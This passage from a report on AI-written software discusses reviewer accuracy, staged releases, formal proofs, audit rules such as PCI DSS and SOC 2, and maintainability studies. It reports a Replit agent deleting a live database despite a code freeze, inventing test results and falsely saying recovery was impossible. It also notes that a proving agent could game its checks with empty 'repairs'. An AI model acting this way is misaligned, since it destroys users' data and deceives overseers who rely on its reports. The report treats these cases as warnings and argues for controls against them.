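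The case does not show that agents write worse code than people. Hacktron says first versions by human programmers are just as fragile. A new implementation can also avoid the original's mistakes. According to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026), none of the Next.js flaws that researchers disclosed in May 2026 affected the latest release of vinext. But critical flaws in vinext still got past more than 2,000 tests and a round of AI review, and the project has far better tests than most companies do.

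### How accurate AI reviewers are

An AI reviewer receives a change, usually with some of the surrounding code, and lists suspected faults. It can miss real faults and raise false alarms.

Anthropic, which uses its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, has published the largest count of false alarms. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, a false alarm rate of 5.8%. The confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that maintainers will probably never fix. Anthropic also sends the more serious findings for checking first, so the unchecked ones may be less reliable.

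That count can't show how many flaws the models missed, because nobody knows how many the software contains. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which looked back at its own incidents and found that its reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs. When Hacktron compared models in its own tool in early 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught everything the other models found, Claude Opus 4.6 missed a lot, and GPT-5.2 did worst. Hacktron gives no numbers, and newer models have since replaced all three.

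The 94.2% figure also does not carry over to everyday pull requests, most of which contain no serious flaw. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flawed changes and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 20 changes in 100 are flawed, it raises 16 correct warnings and four false ones, so 80% of its warnings are right. If two in 100 are flawed, the same reviewer raises an average of 1.6 correct warnings and 4.9 false ones, so about 25% are right. Engineers who see about three false warnings for every real one may stop reading the warnings.

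Hacktron's researcher found that the scanner often misjudged how serious a flaw was. Finding bugs was easy, but someone who knew how a company would use the software still had to decide which ones mattered.

#### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

Two models trained on similar code may miss the same faults. They may also work from the same incomplete request, so neither checks for a requirement it leaves out.

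A second AI reviewer adds little if it misses the same kinds of flaws as the first. Suppose 100 changes contain ten flaws, and each reviewer independently catches 70% of the flaws it is able to detect. If both can detect all ten, the first reviewer leaves three and the second reduces that to 0.9 on average. If five of the ten are of a kind that neither can detect, the first leaves 6.5 and the second reduces that only to 5.45, although the company has paid for twice as much review.

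Using a model from a different company may reduce the overlap, but Hacktron's comparison gives little support for this. The best model found everything the others did, so adding them would have cost more and found nothing new. Giving the reviewer different information and a different goal may help more. Hacktron told its tool where an attacker might strike and asked it to look for weaknesses there, whereas the main test of each vinext change was whether it behaved like Next.js.

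Jha and colleagues conclude that most proposed defences for vibe coding depend on a model's judgement and address one threat at a time. A company that wants its checks to fail in different ways therefore needs some that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as scanners, proofs and tests of the running program.

#### More findings than fixes

Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects by early November. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and, to Anthropic's knowledge, fixed 629 flaws, about 12% of those reported. That share should rise because fixes take time, but Anthropic is also behind on its own checking and says human review limits how many findings it can report.

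A company that owns its code can act faster than volunteers and have an agent write a repair the same day. But the repair also needs checking, since it may break something else. A second AI reviewer therefore makes software safer only if somebody has time to deal with what it finds. Otherwise, the company accumulates known weaknesses in a product it is still running.

### Releasing in stages and undoing mistakes

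The OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes merges quickly and repairs mistakes afterwards because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". From August 2025, three engineers, later seven, directed agents that wrote about a million lines of code in five months, starting with GPT-5. The agents opened and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People may review a change but don't have to. Agents review one another's work and revise it until all the AI reviewers are satisfied, and few checks can block a merge.

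The agents can also run their own copy of the product, operate it through a browser and read its logs and speed measurements. If an engineer asks for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, the agent can check whether it does.

Lopopolo says this approach would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes slowly, and that others should not expect the same results without similar investment in tools. The product was an internal test version with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. The account includes no figures for defects or vulnerabilities, and a mistake in such a product does far less harm than one in a bank's payment system.

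Any company that merges code first and corrects it later needs to limit the damage in between. In a staged release, the new version first receives a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%, while the old version handles the rest. Software compares the two on errors, speed and measures such as completed payments. If the new version does worse than a set limit, the system automatically sends all traffic back to the old one. Otherwise, the share grows in steps to 100%.

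Sending a small share of requests to a new version first catches common failures but often misses rare ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests an hour and sends 10,000 of them to the new version. If one request in a thousand normally fails, engineers expect about ten errors an hour from that version. A bug that breaks one request in ten adds 1,000 errors an hour, and the system reverses the release at once. A bug that breaks one request in 10,000 adds a single error an hour, which looks like chance, but after full release it causes about 100 failures an hour.

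Many security flaws cause no errors. When vinext showed one user another's data, the server recorded a successful request. If an invoice button leaked records, monitoring would show it as heavy use. A rollback can't recover data that an attacker has copied, or undo a payment. Staged release is therefore a strong substitute for reading every line when the worst outcome is a broken page, but a weak one when a mistake can expose customers' records.

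### Machine-checked proofs

Unlike tests, which try only some inputs, a mathematical proof can cover all of them, and a small program called a proof checker can confirm every step. Software engineers long considered such proofs too much work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took about 20 person-years. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The two companies argue in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that AI has removed the main obstacle, the years of expert work.

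The project started from fuzz tests, which the libraries already had. A fuzz test feeds a library large numbers of random inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned these tests into proofs:

1. The system combines a library and its fuzz test into one program. It adds checks that turn any invalid use of memory into a crash.
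2. It joins this program to mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem: for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program finishes without crashing. Nobody writes the theorem by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof, and the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, the system generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude tries again. Since an agent could cheat by "repairing" a program until it does nothing, the project penalises repairs and keeps a log of them for people to audit.

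Claude completed proofs for 239 fuzz tests and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Nobody has to read them, because the Rocq proof checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks.

People still have to trust the proof checker, the models of the processor and Linux, and the theorem itself. The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V, a processor design much less common than x86. Work on x86 is moving quickly. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof for a complete x86 program on Linux.

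#### A true proof about a faulty library

The theorem covers only what the fuzz test does, which may be a small part of the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in pieces. Its read function should never copy more than the data that remains, but by mistake it compares each request with the total size instead. Take 64 bytes of data:

```
first read of 40 bytes     copies bytes 1 to 40
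second read of 40 bytes    copies bytes 41 to 80, but the data ends at 64
```

The second read copies 16 bytes from memory outside the data, which could include another user's information. The fuzz test misses this because it opens the data, reads once and closes it. A single read never goes past the end, so the theorem is true and the proof is correct, but any ordinary program that reads twice triggers the bug.

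Across 29 of the libraries, the fuzz tests used on average 22.1% of the functions that other programs can call. Lim and colleagues had agents write broader tests that call the functions in any permitted order, which raised the average to 89.3%. Running these tests as ordinary fuzz tests exposed new bugs. Nobody has yet proved the broader tests, which will be harder because a proof must hold after any sequence of calls.

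A second example shows that proofs can work well within their limits. Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that decompressing compressed data returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip in April 2026, in which a Claude agent ran 105 million trials without knowing about the proofs. The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on. The agent could also crash the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, for which nobody had written a proof.

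#### Who decides what to prove

These results concern libraries that compress files or read data formats. Vibe-coded products are mostly web applications, whose usual languages already prevent most memory errors, and many of their flaws concern who may see what. A proof could cover that too. For the invoice button, the theorem might be:

for every customer *c* and every invoice *i* that the button gives to *c*, the owner of *i* is *c*

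If the proof succeeds and the models behind it are accurate, no request can make the button leak an invoice. But if the firm promised customers that their outside accountants could download invoices too, the theorem is the wrong one to prove, because a successful proof would guarantee that those accountants can't.

Companies have begun to prove that their software follows business rules. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, proved that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. The company's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* says the proof took four person-weeks in July 2025 and that agents could now probably do more than 95% of it. The proof covers a mathematical model of the system, so the code itself could differ from what was proved.

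The verification specialists Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model it. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had agents write the proofs, including one of 183,268 lines for a 338-line function, while people wrote and reviewed the statements to prove. Such a statement can be short enough to read closely even when the code and its proof are not. Lim and colleagues left out two large security libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions, and a test program covering them all would have been too long for a person to review properly.

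## What auditors and regulators ask of AI-written code

Even if a machine-checked proof showed that the invoice button never gives a customer someone else's invoices, an auditor would still ask who requested the button, who approved it and who put it on the live site. No auditor can read all the code a company produces in a year, so compliance rests largely on evidence that the company controls how its code changes.

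Auditors often pick a change that is already live and look for the records behind it: a request with a reason, the author's name, a reviewer's approval, test results, and the name of whoever released it. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, assessors examine recent changes and trace each one to its change control records, and a change without records fails this test.

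Vibe coding usually leaves few records. One person describes the change in a chat, the agent saves it straight to the codebase, and the same person publishes it. Most of the repositories that Deng and colleagues audited did not contain the conversations with the agent. An agent can write a convincing description of a change months later, but it can't provide evidence of an approval that nobody gave, so a company has to collect evidence while the work is going on.

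### What the main standards and laws require

| Rule | Who it applies to | What it requires of software | Must a person read the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Service companies whose customers want a report | Authorised, tested, documented and approved changes | Only if the company's own controls promise it |
| ISO 27001 | Organisations that want the certificate | Controls that match the organisation's risks | Only if the organisation's own controls promise it |
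| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Organisations that handle payment card data | Security review before release, approval, separate roles | Only if the company chooses manual review |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies listed in the United States | Controls over systems behind the financial statements | No explicit rule |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US healthcare organisations and their contractors | Access limits, activity logs, risk analysis | No |
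| NIST's secure development framework | Software producers, voluntarily | Human review, automated analysis or both | The organisation decides |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Secure design, testing and years of fixes | No |

None of these rules bans AI-written code or requires a person to read every line. Most predate coding agents and have no separate provisions for the code agents write. The Cyber Resilience Act does refer to AI, but as a kind of product that a company sells.

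In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria published by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Under the criterion on software changes, a company should authorise, document, test and approve them, but it can choose how. The auditor tests the controls that the company has described. If a company says that a second engineer reviews every change and then lets agents merge small changes alone, it breaks its own control, even though the criteria don't require that control. A company that starts using agents may therefore need to revise the descriptions of its controls before its next audit.

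ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages its security risks. Its annex lists controls on secure coding, change management, separation of duties, and separate development and live environments. An organisation may omit a control if it can justify the omission, so two certified companies can treat agent-written code quite differently.

**Financial reporting.** Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies listed in the United States assess their controls over financial reporting every year. Auditors look at who can change the programs that produce the accounts. If an agent changed how the invoicing product rounds tax, the error on each invoice might be tiny, but it could affect customers' accounts.

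There is some evidence that such audits improve security. Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, studied cases in which US inspectors had found faults in how audit firms tested IT controls. When auditors improved that testing, their clients became significantly less likely to suffer a data breach. The study covers public companies, which have larger audit budgets than most firms that vibe-code their products.

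**Health data.** The US rules under HIPAA concern patients' data more than the code that handles it. Organisations must limit access, log activity, assess risks and reassess them when their systems change. A vibe-coded patient portal could break these rules through a missing access check, like those on sites built with Lovable. An employee could also break them by pasting real patient records into a prompt, unless the AI company has signed the contract that HIPAA requires from contractors who handle such data.

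NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the Secure Software Development Framework as voluntary guidance. Version 1.1, from 2022, lets each organisation decide whether to have people read the code, tools analyse it, or both. NIST added a companion document in 2024, but it mainly covers how companies build AI models.

**The Cyber Resilience Act.** This EU regulation applies to software that people install and to devices that connect to a network. A service that runs only on a website mostly falls outside it. The invoicing firm's phone app would fall within it, along with the firm's own servers that the app needs in order to work. The regulation sets two main dates:

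- From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72.
- From 11 December 2027, the remaining duties apply. Manufacturers must assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable flaws, keep a list of the components inside, and fix flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years.

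Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the regulation, a company that sells a product under its own name is the manufacturer, even if someone else developed it, so it can't pass responsibility to the AI tool that wrote the code. The support period may be the hardest requirement for vibe-coded products to meet, because the company has to keep repairing code that none of its staff has read.

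### A payment page that one engineer approved alone

PCI DSS has the most detailed rules about code of these regimes. The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by the card companies, retired version 4.0 at the end of 2024, leaving 4.0.1 as the only active version.

Suppose the invoicing firm hosts a page where customers pay by card, and it wants a button that pays several invoices at once. An engineer gives the request to a coding agent, which writes the change. The tests pass, and the engineer approves the change and releases it without reading it. But the agent has made the customer's browser add up the total and send it to the server:

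```
invoices=1041,1042,1043&amount=1840.00    what the page sends
invoices=1041,1042,1043&amount=1.00       what an attacker sends
```

The server charges whatever amount it receives and marks all three invoices as paid. The tests missed this because they covered only the intended use of the button. PCI DSS requires developers to guard against this kind of attack, which manipulates the part of an application that runs in the browser.

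PCI DSS requires a security review of custom code before release. When people do the review, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the author, and management must approve the code. The standard does not define who the author of agent-written code is, but a change fails either way if one engineer prompts the agent, reviews the code and approves it. An engineer who counts as the author has approved their own work. Even if the agent counts as the author and the engineer as a separate reviewer, the engineer can't also be the approver. In a note to the rule, the PCI Security Standards Council accepts as management someone who is formally accountable for releases and is neither the author nor the reviewer.

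The firm could instead choose automated review, which PCI DSS also allows. The rule about a second reader would then not apply, because it covers only manual reviews. The firm would still need a documented approval, and it would have to separate development roles from those that run the live system. That separation is meant to ensure that one person cannot hide fraud or a mistake without another's help, but in the example one engineer controls everything.

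#### Why a second agent does not separate duties

The engineer might ask another agent to review and approve the change. This could well catch the fault in the payment amount, but it would not separate duties, because the engineer could instruct both agents and so hide something without anyone else's help.

Software that enforces separation of duties can let an engineer approve code they prompted an AI agent to write. Many such systems check only that the author's account differs from the approver's. If the agent opens the pull request from its own account, the engineer's approval passes the check, and the system records two different names. The rule needs to compare the approver with the person who instructed the agent.

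The PCI Security Standards Council's principles for AI in payment environments rule out approval by an AI system because an AI cannot accept responsibility. A particular person should be responsible for what each system does. Many engineers expect something different, since respondents to the LeadDev survey split over who is accountable when agents write and review code. The principles also recommend that each AI system have its own login details, which a company can track and cancel, and that logs record the prompts and, where possible, the system's reasoning.

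The principles are guidance, while PCI DSS binds companies through their contracts with banks and card companies. The principles allow AI systems to write, test and release software if a person oversees the whole process, and to carry out a decision once a person has approved it. For security patches, approval may range from a separate decision for each machine to one decision for a whole class of patches. A payments company could argue that the same reasoning lets it approve low-risk changes in advance. A production line like StrongDM's, where no one reviews the code, would be harder to defend for the payment page unless a person at least approved each release.

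#### A version that passes

The firm can keep the agent and the engineer and still pass, if it adds three people and better records:

| Step | Version that fails | Version that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A prompt that nobody saves | A product manager records the reason for the change, and the engineer adds its effect on card security |
| Writing | The agent uses the engineer's account | The agent uses its own account, a log keeps the prompts, and the engineer is responsible for the work |
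| Testing | Tests of normal use | Tests of normal use and of common attacks, with test card numbers |
| Review | The engineer clicks "approve" | A second engineer with secure coding training reads the change and finds the fault in the amount, and the agent repairs it |
| Approval | The same engineer | A release manager who neither wrote nor reviewed the change |
| Release | The engineer copies the code to the live site | An automatic system releases only the approved version and can restore the previous one |

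The last row matters because an agent works fast. If it could edit the code after the release manager approved it, the records would describe different code from what customers use. The release system should cancel the approval whenever the code changes.

PCI DSS allows people in very small teams, such as a three-person start-up without a release manager, to hold several roles if extra procedures keep them accountable. For example, a developer may use one account with broad privileges in development and another with only ordinary access to the live system. An assessor would have to judge whether the procedures are enough.

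Even the passing version depends on the second engineer reading the code carefully. The PCI guidance notes that code review is tiring and works best on small amounts of code at a time, advice that is hard to follow when agents make more and larger changes.

### Why agents should not reach the live database

In July 2025, software founder Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, according to ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage IT. Lemkin had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to do this. The agent also made up test results and claimed that nobody could restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin then recovered the data by hand.

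Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's later statement that it had "violated explicit instructions" during a freeze meant to prevent such damage. The statement was right about the instructions, but the agent had already been wrong about the recovery and had invented test results. Auditors therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of its work and need evidence from logs that the agent can't edit.

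Lemkin's eleven warnings were text in a prompt, and a prompt can only make a mistake less likely. The agent still had permission to delete the data, and a company can remove the risk by withholding that permission. PCI DSS requires companies to separate development and live systems and enforce the separation with access controls. This rule is much older than coding agents because people make the same mistake. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database while trying to repair a copy of it.

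Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the service would automatically separate the two databases. It would also improve its tools for restoring data and add a mode in which users can plan with the agent without touching the live application. In its documentation, Replit explains how the separation works. A program finds its database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which has a different value in each place:

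```
agent's session    DATABASE_URL  →  development database
published app      DATABASE_URL  →  production database
```

The agent can still run the command that caused the damage in 2025, but the command now deletes test records. Customers' records are in a separate database that the agent cannot change.

Separate development and live databases stop the agent from changing the live one on its own, but some risk remains when the user publishes. According to Replit, publishing applies to the live database any changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database, such as deleting a column or table. A user who publishes without checking could therefore lose real data. Somebody still has to review the changes, which is why auditors ask who approved each release.

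### What governments and professional bodies advise

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)* on 26 October 2026. The guidance defines vibe coding broadly, as generating code from plain-language instructions, with the user reviewing the tool's suggestions and remaining responsible for checking the result. Karpathy did neither, so the agency is in effect asking people not to vibe code in his sense when the software matters.

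The central advice is to make review, testing and approval stricter as risk rises. A prototype that uses no sensitive data needs less oversight than a login system or a tool that handles personal information or supports critical infrastructure. The guidance also covers packages, leaks, and the origin of generated code, which can affect who owns it.

The agency is unusual in treating sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with its user, as a security risk. Asking "This login is secure, isn't it?" encourages the model to say yes. The agency suggests neutral questions that don't reveal the hoped-for answer, such as "How could someone get into another person's account?" This advice is sensible but may not achieve much alone, since asking an agent to check its own changes barely helped in the replay by Deng and colleagues. The agency also warns users not to take the AI's agreement as proof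 that code is secure.

ISACA turns the same idea into three levels:

| Level | Examples | What ISACA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Green light | Prototypes, dashboards, internal tools, scripts outside the live system | Light human review, saved prompts, no real customer data |
| Caution zone | Customer-facing screens, business rules, links to other services, internal admin tools | Human review, version control, and testing in a separate environment |
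| Red light | Financial and healthcare systems, regulated work, login systems | Restrict or prohibit; otherwise deep review, full audit logs and secure coding standards |

Under this scheme, the invoicing firm could vibe-code a dashboard that shows made-up sales figures. The invoice button would fall in the caution zone, and the payment page would get a red light. The levels are easier for a company to apply than the Canadian spectrum, but the boundaries between them can be unclear. For example, "internal tools" get a green light, while "internal admin tools" belong in the caution zone. ISACA also warns that a simple application can carry more risk if it uses personal information or connects to outside services.

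A project can also change level without anyone deciding that it should. An employee might build a dashboard with invented data, find it useful, then load the real customer list and share a link. Red Access's findings show how easily such tools end up on the open web. A company using ISACA's levels would need to check periodically whether its green projects still qualify as green.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a harsher view of current practice. Computer Weekly reports that in March 2026 its senior staff described vibe coding as an "intolerable risk" for many organisations as things stood, though they also saw "glimpses of a new paradigm" in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, urging security professionals to "seize the disruptive vibe coding opportunity" while quickly developing safeguards. Horne also wants AI companies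 to train coding tools not to introduce flaws. This puts part of the duty on toolmakers, whereas the Canadian guidance addresses the organisations that use the tools. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* reports that the NCSC expects vibe coding to affect the market for online business software, presumably because customers could build some of it themselves. They would then take on the security work that their suppliers used to do.

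The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and the BSI, published joint advice on AI coding assistants in 2024, before the term "vibe coding" existed. They recommended that developers check generated code and that companies expand their quality and security teams as the tools make developers more productive.

None of this guidance is binding, and nobody can certify a company against it. But ISACA's levels can become enforceable if a company writes them into its own policy. A SOC 2 auditor could then check whether projects at the red level had full audit logs, and report any that did not.

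### What a certificate does not prove

A company can have an accurate SOC 2 report and still ship unsafe software. An invoicing firm, for example, might have a request, a reviewer and an approver for every change, yet its invoice button could show customers each other's invoices because the reviewer never checked whose invoices it fetches. A Type I report covers only whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months, but it gives no assurance about what the company did afterwards. Both cover only the systems the report describes, which may leave out a tool that one department vibe-coded last month.

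Auditors also test samples. Suppose the firm released 2,000 changes in a year, and agents merged 40 of them (2%) without any approval. If the auditor picks 25 changes at random, the chance of missing all 40 is about

0.98^25 ≈ 0.60

so the auditor would probably find nothing wrong. If 10% of changes had no approval, the chance of missing them would fall to about 7%. A clean sample is good evidence against widespread neglect but weak evidence that no agent ever slipped a change through.

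All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. Delve, a compliance start-up that had been valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. In March 2026, a former client writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company gave clients invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and drafted auditors' conclusions that the audit firms simply signed. If so, Delve, like the engineer who approved their own payment page, judged controls it had helped to set up.

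According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations include conclusions that existed before the observation period ended. Development Corporate reports DeepDelver's finding that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports (99.8%) shared identical passages, including the same grammatical errors.

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies issuing any reports. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, that the minutes were templates for clients to adapt, and that reports based on the same standards will look alike. Shared standards explain identical lists of controls, but not identical test results, if the reports contain them. Delve also says that clients receive a draft report before the auditors test anything. This need not be improper, because the company under audit normally writes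 the part of a SOC 2 report that describes its systems. The question is whether the drafts also contained the auditor's tests and conclusions, as DeepDelver alleges.

In a later, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik admits that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. He offered clients free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from Delve's network and stopped all automation that touched audit work. He also blames a cyberattack by someone who bought Delve's service under false pretences and stole its data. That may explain how the reports leaked, but stolen reports could still be genuine. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) notes that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. No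 court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

DeepDelver is an anonymous accuser, but the account includes details that embarrass the writer. The writer's company adopted Delve's ready-made policies because it lacked time to rewrite them, though it knew they described security measures it did not have. It also paid only $6,000, down from an opening price of $15,000, for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. If the whole fee had gone to the test, it would have paid for the work at $30 an hour and left nothing for the two audits. A price that low gives a customer reason to doubt the work, whether or not the other allegations are true.

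DeepDelver names Lovable among Delve's clients. This does not show that Lovable lacked the controls its report described. However, companies that build on Lovable may cite that report to their own customers, so a doubtful report could reach people who have no contact with the auditor.

In May 2026 the accounting profession tightened the reviews that firms carry out on one another's work, without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the new instructions. If a firm's audits look suspiciously fast or alike, reviewers should select several, often about five, and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for different clients, the audits do not meet professional standards. A firm could fail on this ground even if nobody meant to deceive. KPMG, which sells audits and so has a commercial interest in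 the matter, warns that automated compliance platforms may confirm that a control exists without showing that it works.

Before signing a contract, a customer can do a small version of the auditor's test by asking the seller to pick a few recent agent-written changes and show who requested, reviewed and released each one. A seller with working change control should be able to answer within a day. The customer can also read the full SOC 2 report, which sellers usually share under a confidentiality agreement. It names the audit firm, the systems and period covered, and any failures the auditor found.

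## Whether agent-written code costs more to maintain

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the invoicing firm will normally have to fix flaws in its phone app for at least five years, and its customers will want new features throughout. The app's cost over that time depends largely on how much work each change takes. For each one, someone has to find every place that needs changing, change them all, and check that nothing else broke.

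Suppose a country changes its rule for rounding tax. If a firm's product rounds tax in one function, an engineer edits that function and reruns the tests. If an agent wrote the rounding separately into the invoice page, the spreadsheet export, the payment page and the monthly report, the change takes four edits, and an engineer who finds only three leaves customers with two different totals. Tests of the product's current behaviour can't reveal this extra work, because both versions behave the same until the rule changes.

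### Measuring the effort of a change nobody has made yet

Researchers usually can't wait five years to see what a program costs to maintain, so they estimate it from the code. They typically measure the complexity of the functions, the amount of duplicated code, and the number of static analysis warnings.

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent routes through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions it makes, such as "if the customer is abroad". Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, combine this count with length to give each function a mass:

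mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

They then measure "structural erosion", the share of a program's mass in functions with a complexity above 10. In the invented example below, an agent has to add discounts, refunds and foreign currencies to a small invoicing program. It can put everything into the existing totals function or write a new function for each.

| Function | At first | All added to the totals function | New functions |
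|---|---|---|---|
| Export | 4 × √16 = 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Login | 3 × √9 = 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Totals | 5 × √25 = 25 | 12 × √64 = 96 | 25 |
| Discounts | – | – | 3 × √16 = 12 |
| Refunds | – | – | 3 × √16 = 12 |
| Currencies | – | – | 4 × √16 = 16 |
| Total mass | 50 | 121 | 90 |
| Erosion | 0% | 96 ÷ 121 = 79% | 0% |

Both later versions make the same seven extra decisions and produce the same invoices. The erosion measure is crude, though, because the enlarged totals function would score zero if its complexity were 10 instead of 12. The score also doesn't show whether anyone will need to change that function again.

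Orlanski and colleagues used the measure on 36 programming problems in which an agent writes a program and then extends its own code in steps as the requirements grow. The agent never sees the tests. In one problem, it builds a tool for searching Python files, then has to make the tool handle JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of the first version has to rewrite much of it. In one solution, a function had grown to 117 lines by the last step.

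Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5%. None of the 15 models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, passed every test for any problem from beginning to end. Telling the agents to write clean code reduced the redundant lines in the first version by up to about a third, but the code then got worse at the same rate as without the instructions. The instructions also raised the cost of each step by 12.1% on average.

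Newer models did not always write less eroded code. GPT-5.5 had the lowest erosion, at 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Opus 4.7 had more (0.76) than the older Opus 4.5 (0.70). The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. That comparison is loose because the agents built their programs from scratch in three to eight steps, while the open-source projects were established and had been cleaned up over years.

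### Agents building on human code and on agent code

A more direct test is to give the next change to somebody and see whether it succeeds. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built a framework called CodeThread to do this. They started from 1,377 tasks in four existing benchmarks, each based on a real change to a public project, and split each task into two steps:

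1. They emptied the functions that the real change would later touch, leaving only the names and inputs. An agent filled them in again from a description. The result had to pass all the project's existing tests without already solving the later task.
2. An agent then attempted the original task twice, once on top of the agent's functions and once on top of the human originals. The project's own tests decided whether it had succeeded.

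The agent and the tests are the same in both attempts at the second step, so any systematic difference comes from the code the agent builds on. The researchers ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both from 2025, and the open-weight models GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the agent built on agent-written code instead of human-written code.

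| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the four exceptions are weak evidence of the opposite. The FeatBench comparison uses only 16 tasks, so Claude's gain there is one task and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop is two. The SWE-Bench Pro result is firmer. Three of the four models did clearly worse on that benchmark, which has the longest changes and the most files per change.

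Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, had the largest average drop at 8.21 points, compared with 6.25 for new features and 4.05 for bug fixes. This comparison covers the 406 tasks for which all four models completed the first step properly, and only 70 of those were pure refactoring. Each model also had just one attempt per task, so the order of the task types is less certain than the overall drop.

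#### Why the usual measures did not explain the gap

Patel and colleagues then looked at the 454 cases in which an agent succeeded on one version of the code and failed on the other. In 64.3% of them, the agent succeeded only on the human-written code. If complexity were to blame, the agent-written functions should have been more complex in those cases, but they were not. Four standard measures of complexity and size, applied to the code the agent inherited, did not predict which version the agent would fail on.

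Small differences in how the code treats bad input did predict it. When the agent's version had changed an input check or the handling of errors, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. In the invoicing firm's code, such a difference might look like this:

```
customer["tax_id"]        human version: stops with an error if there is no tax number
customer.get("tax_id")    agent version: returns nothing and carries on
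```

Both lines give the same answer for every customer who has a tax number, so a test with ordinary customers passes either way. Then the firm asks for a feature that lists customers whose records are incomplete. An engineer who knows the original code would build the list by catching the error it raises for a missing tax number. The agent's version never raises that error, so the list stays empty.

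This explains only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had an AI model examine 262 failures in which the agent's first version behaved differently from the human one. The difference was still in the code after the second step in 85.9% of them, but it caused the failed test in only 20.6%, which leaves most of the failures unexplained.

The design also favours human code for reasons that have little to do with quality. The later task and its tests come from the project's history, so they fit the code that people wrote. An agent's function can handle a missing value sensibly and still fail a test that expects the original behaviour. Since the projects are public, the models may also have seen the human version in training.

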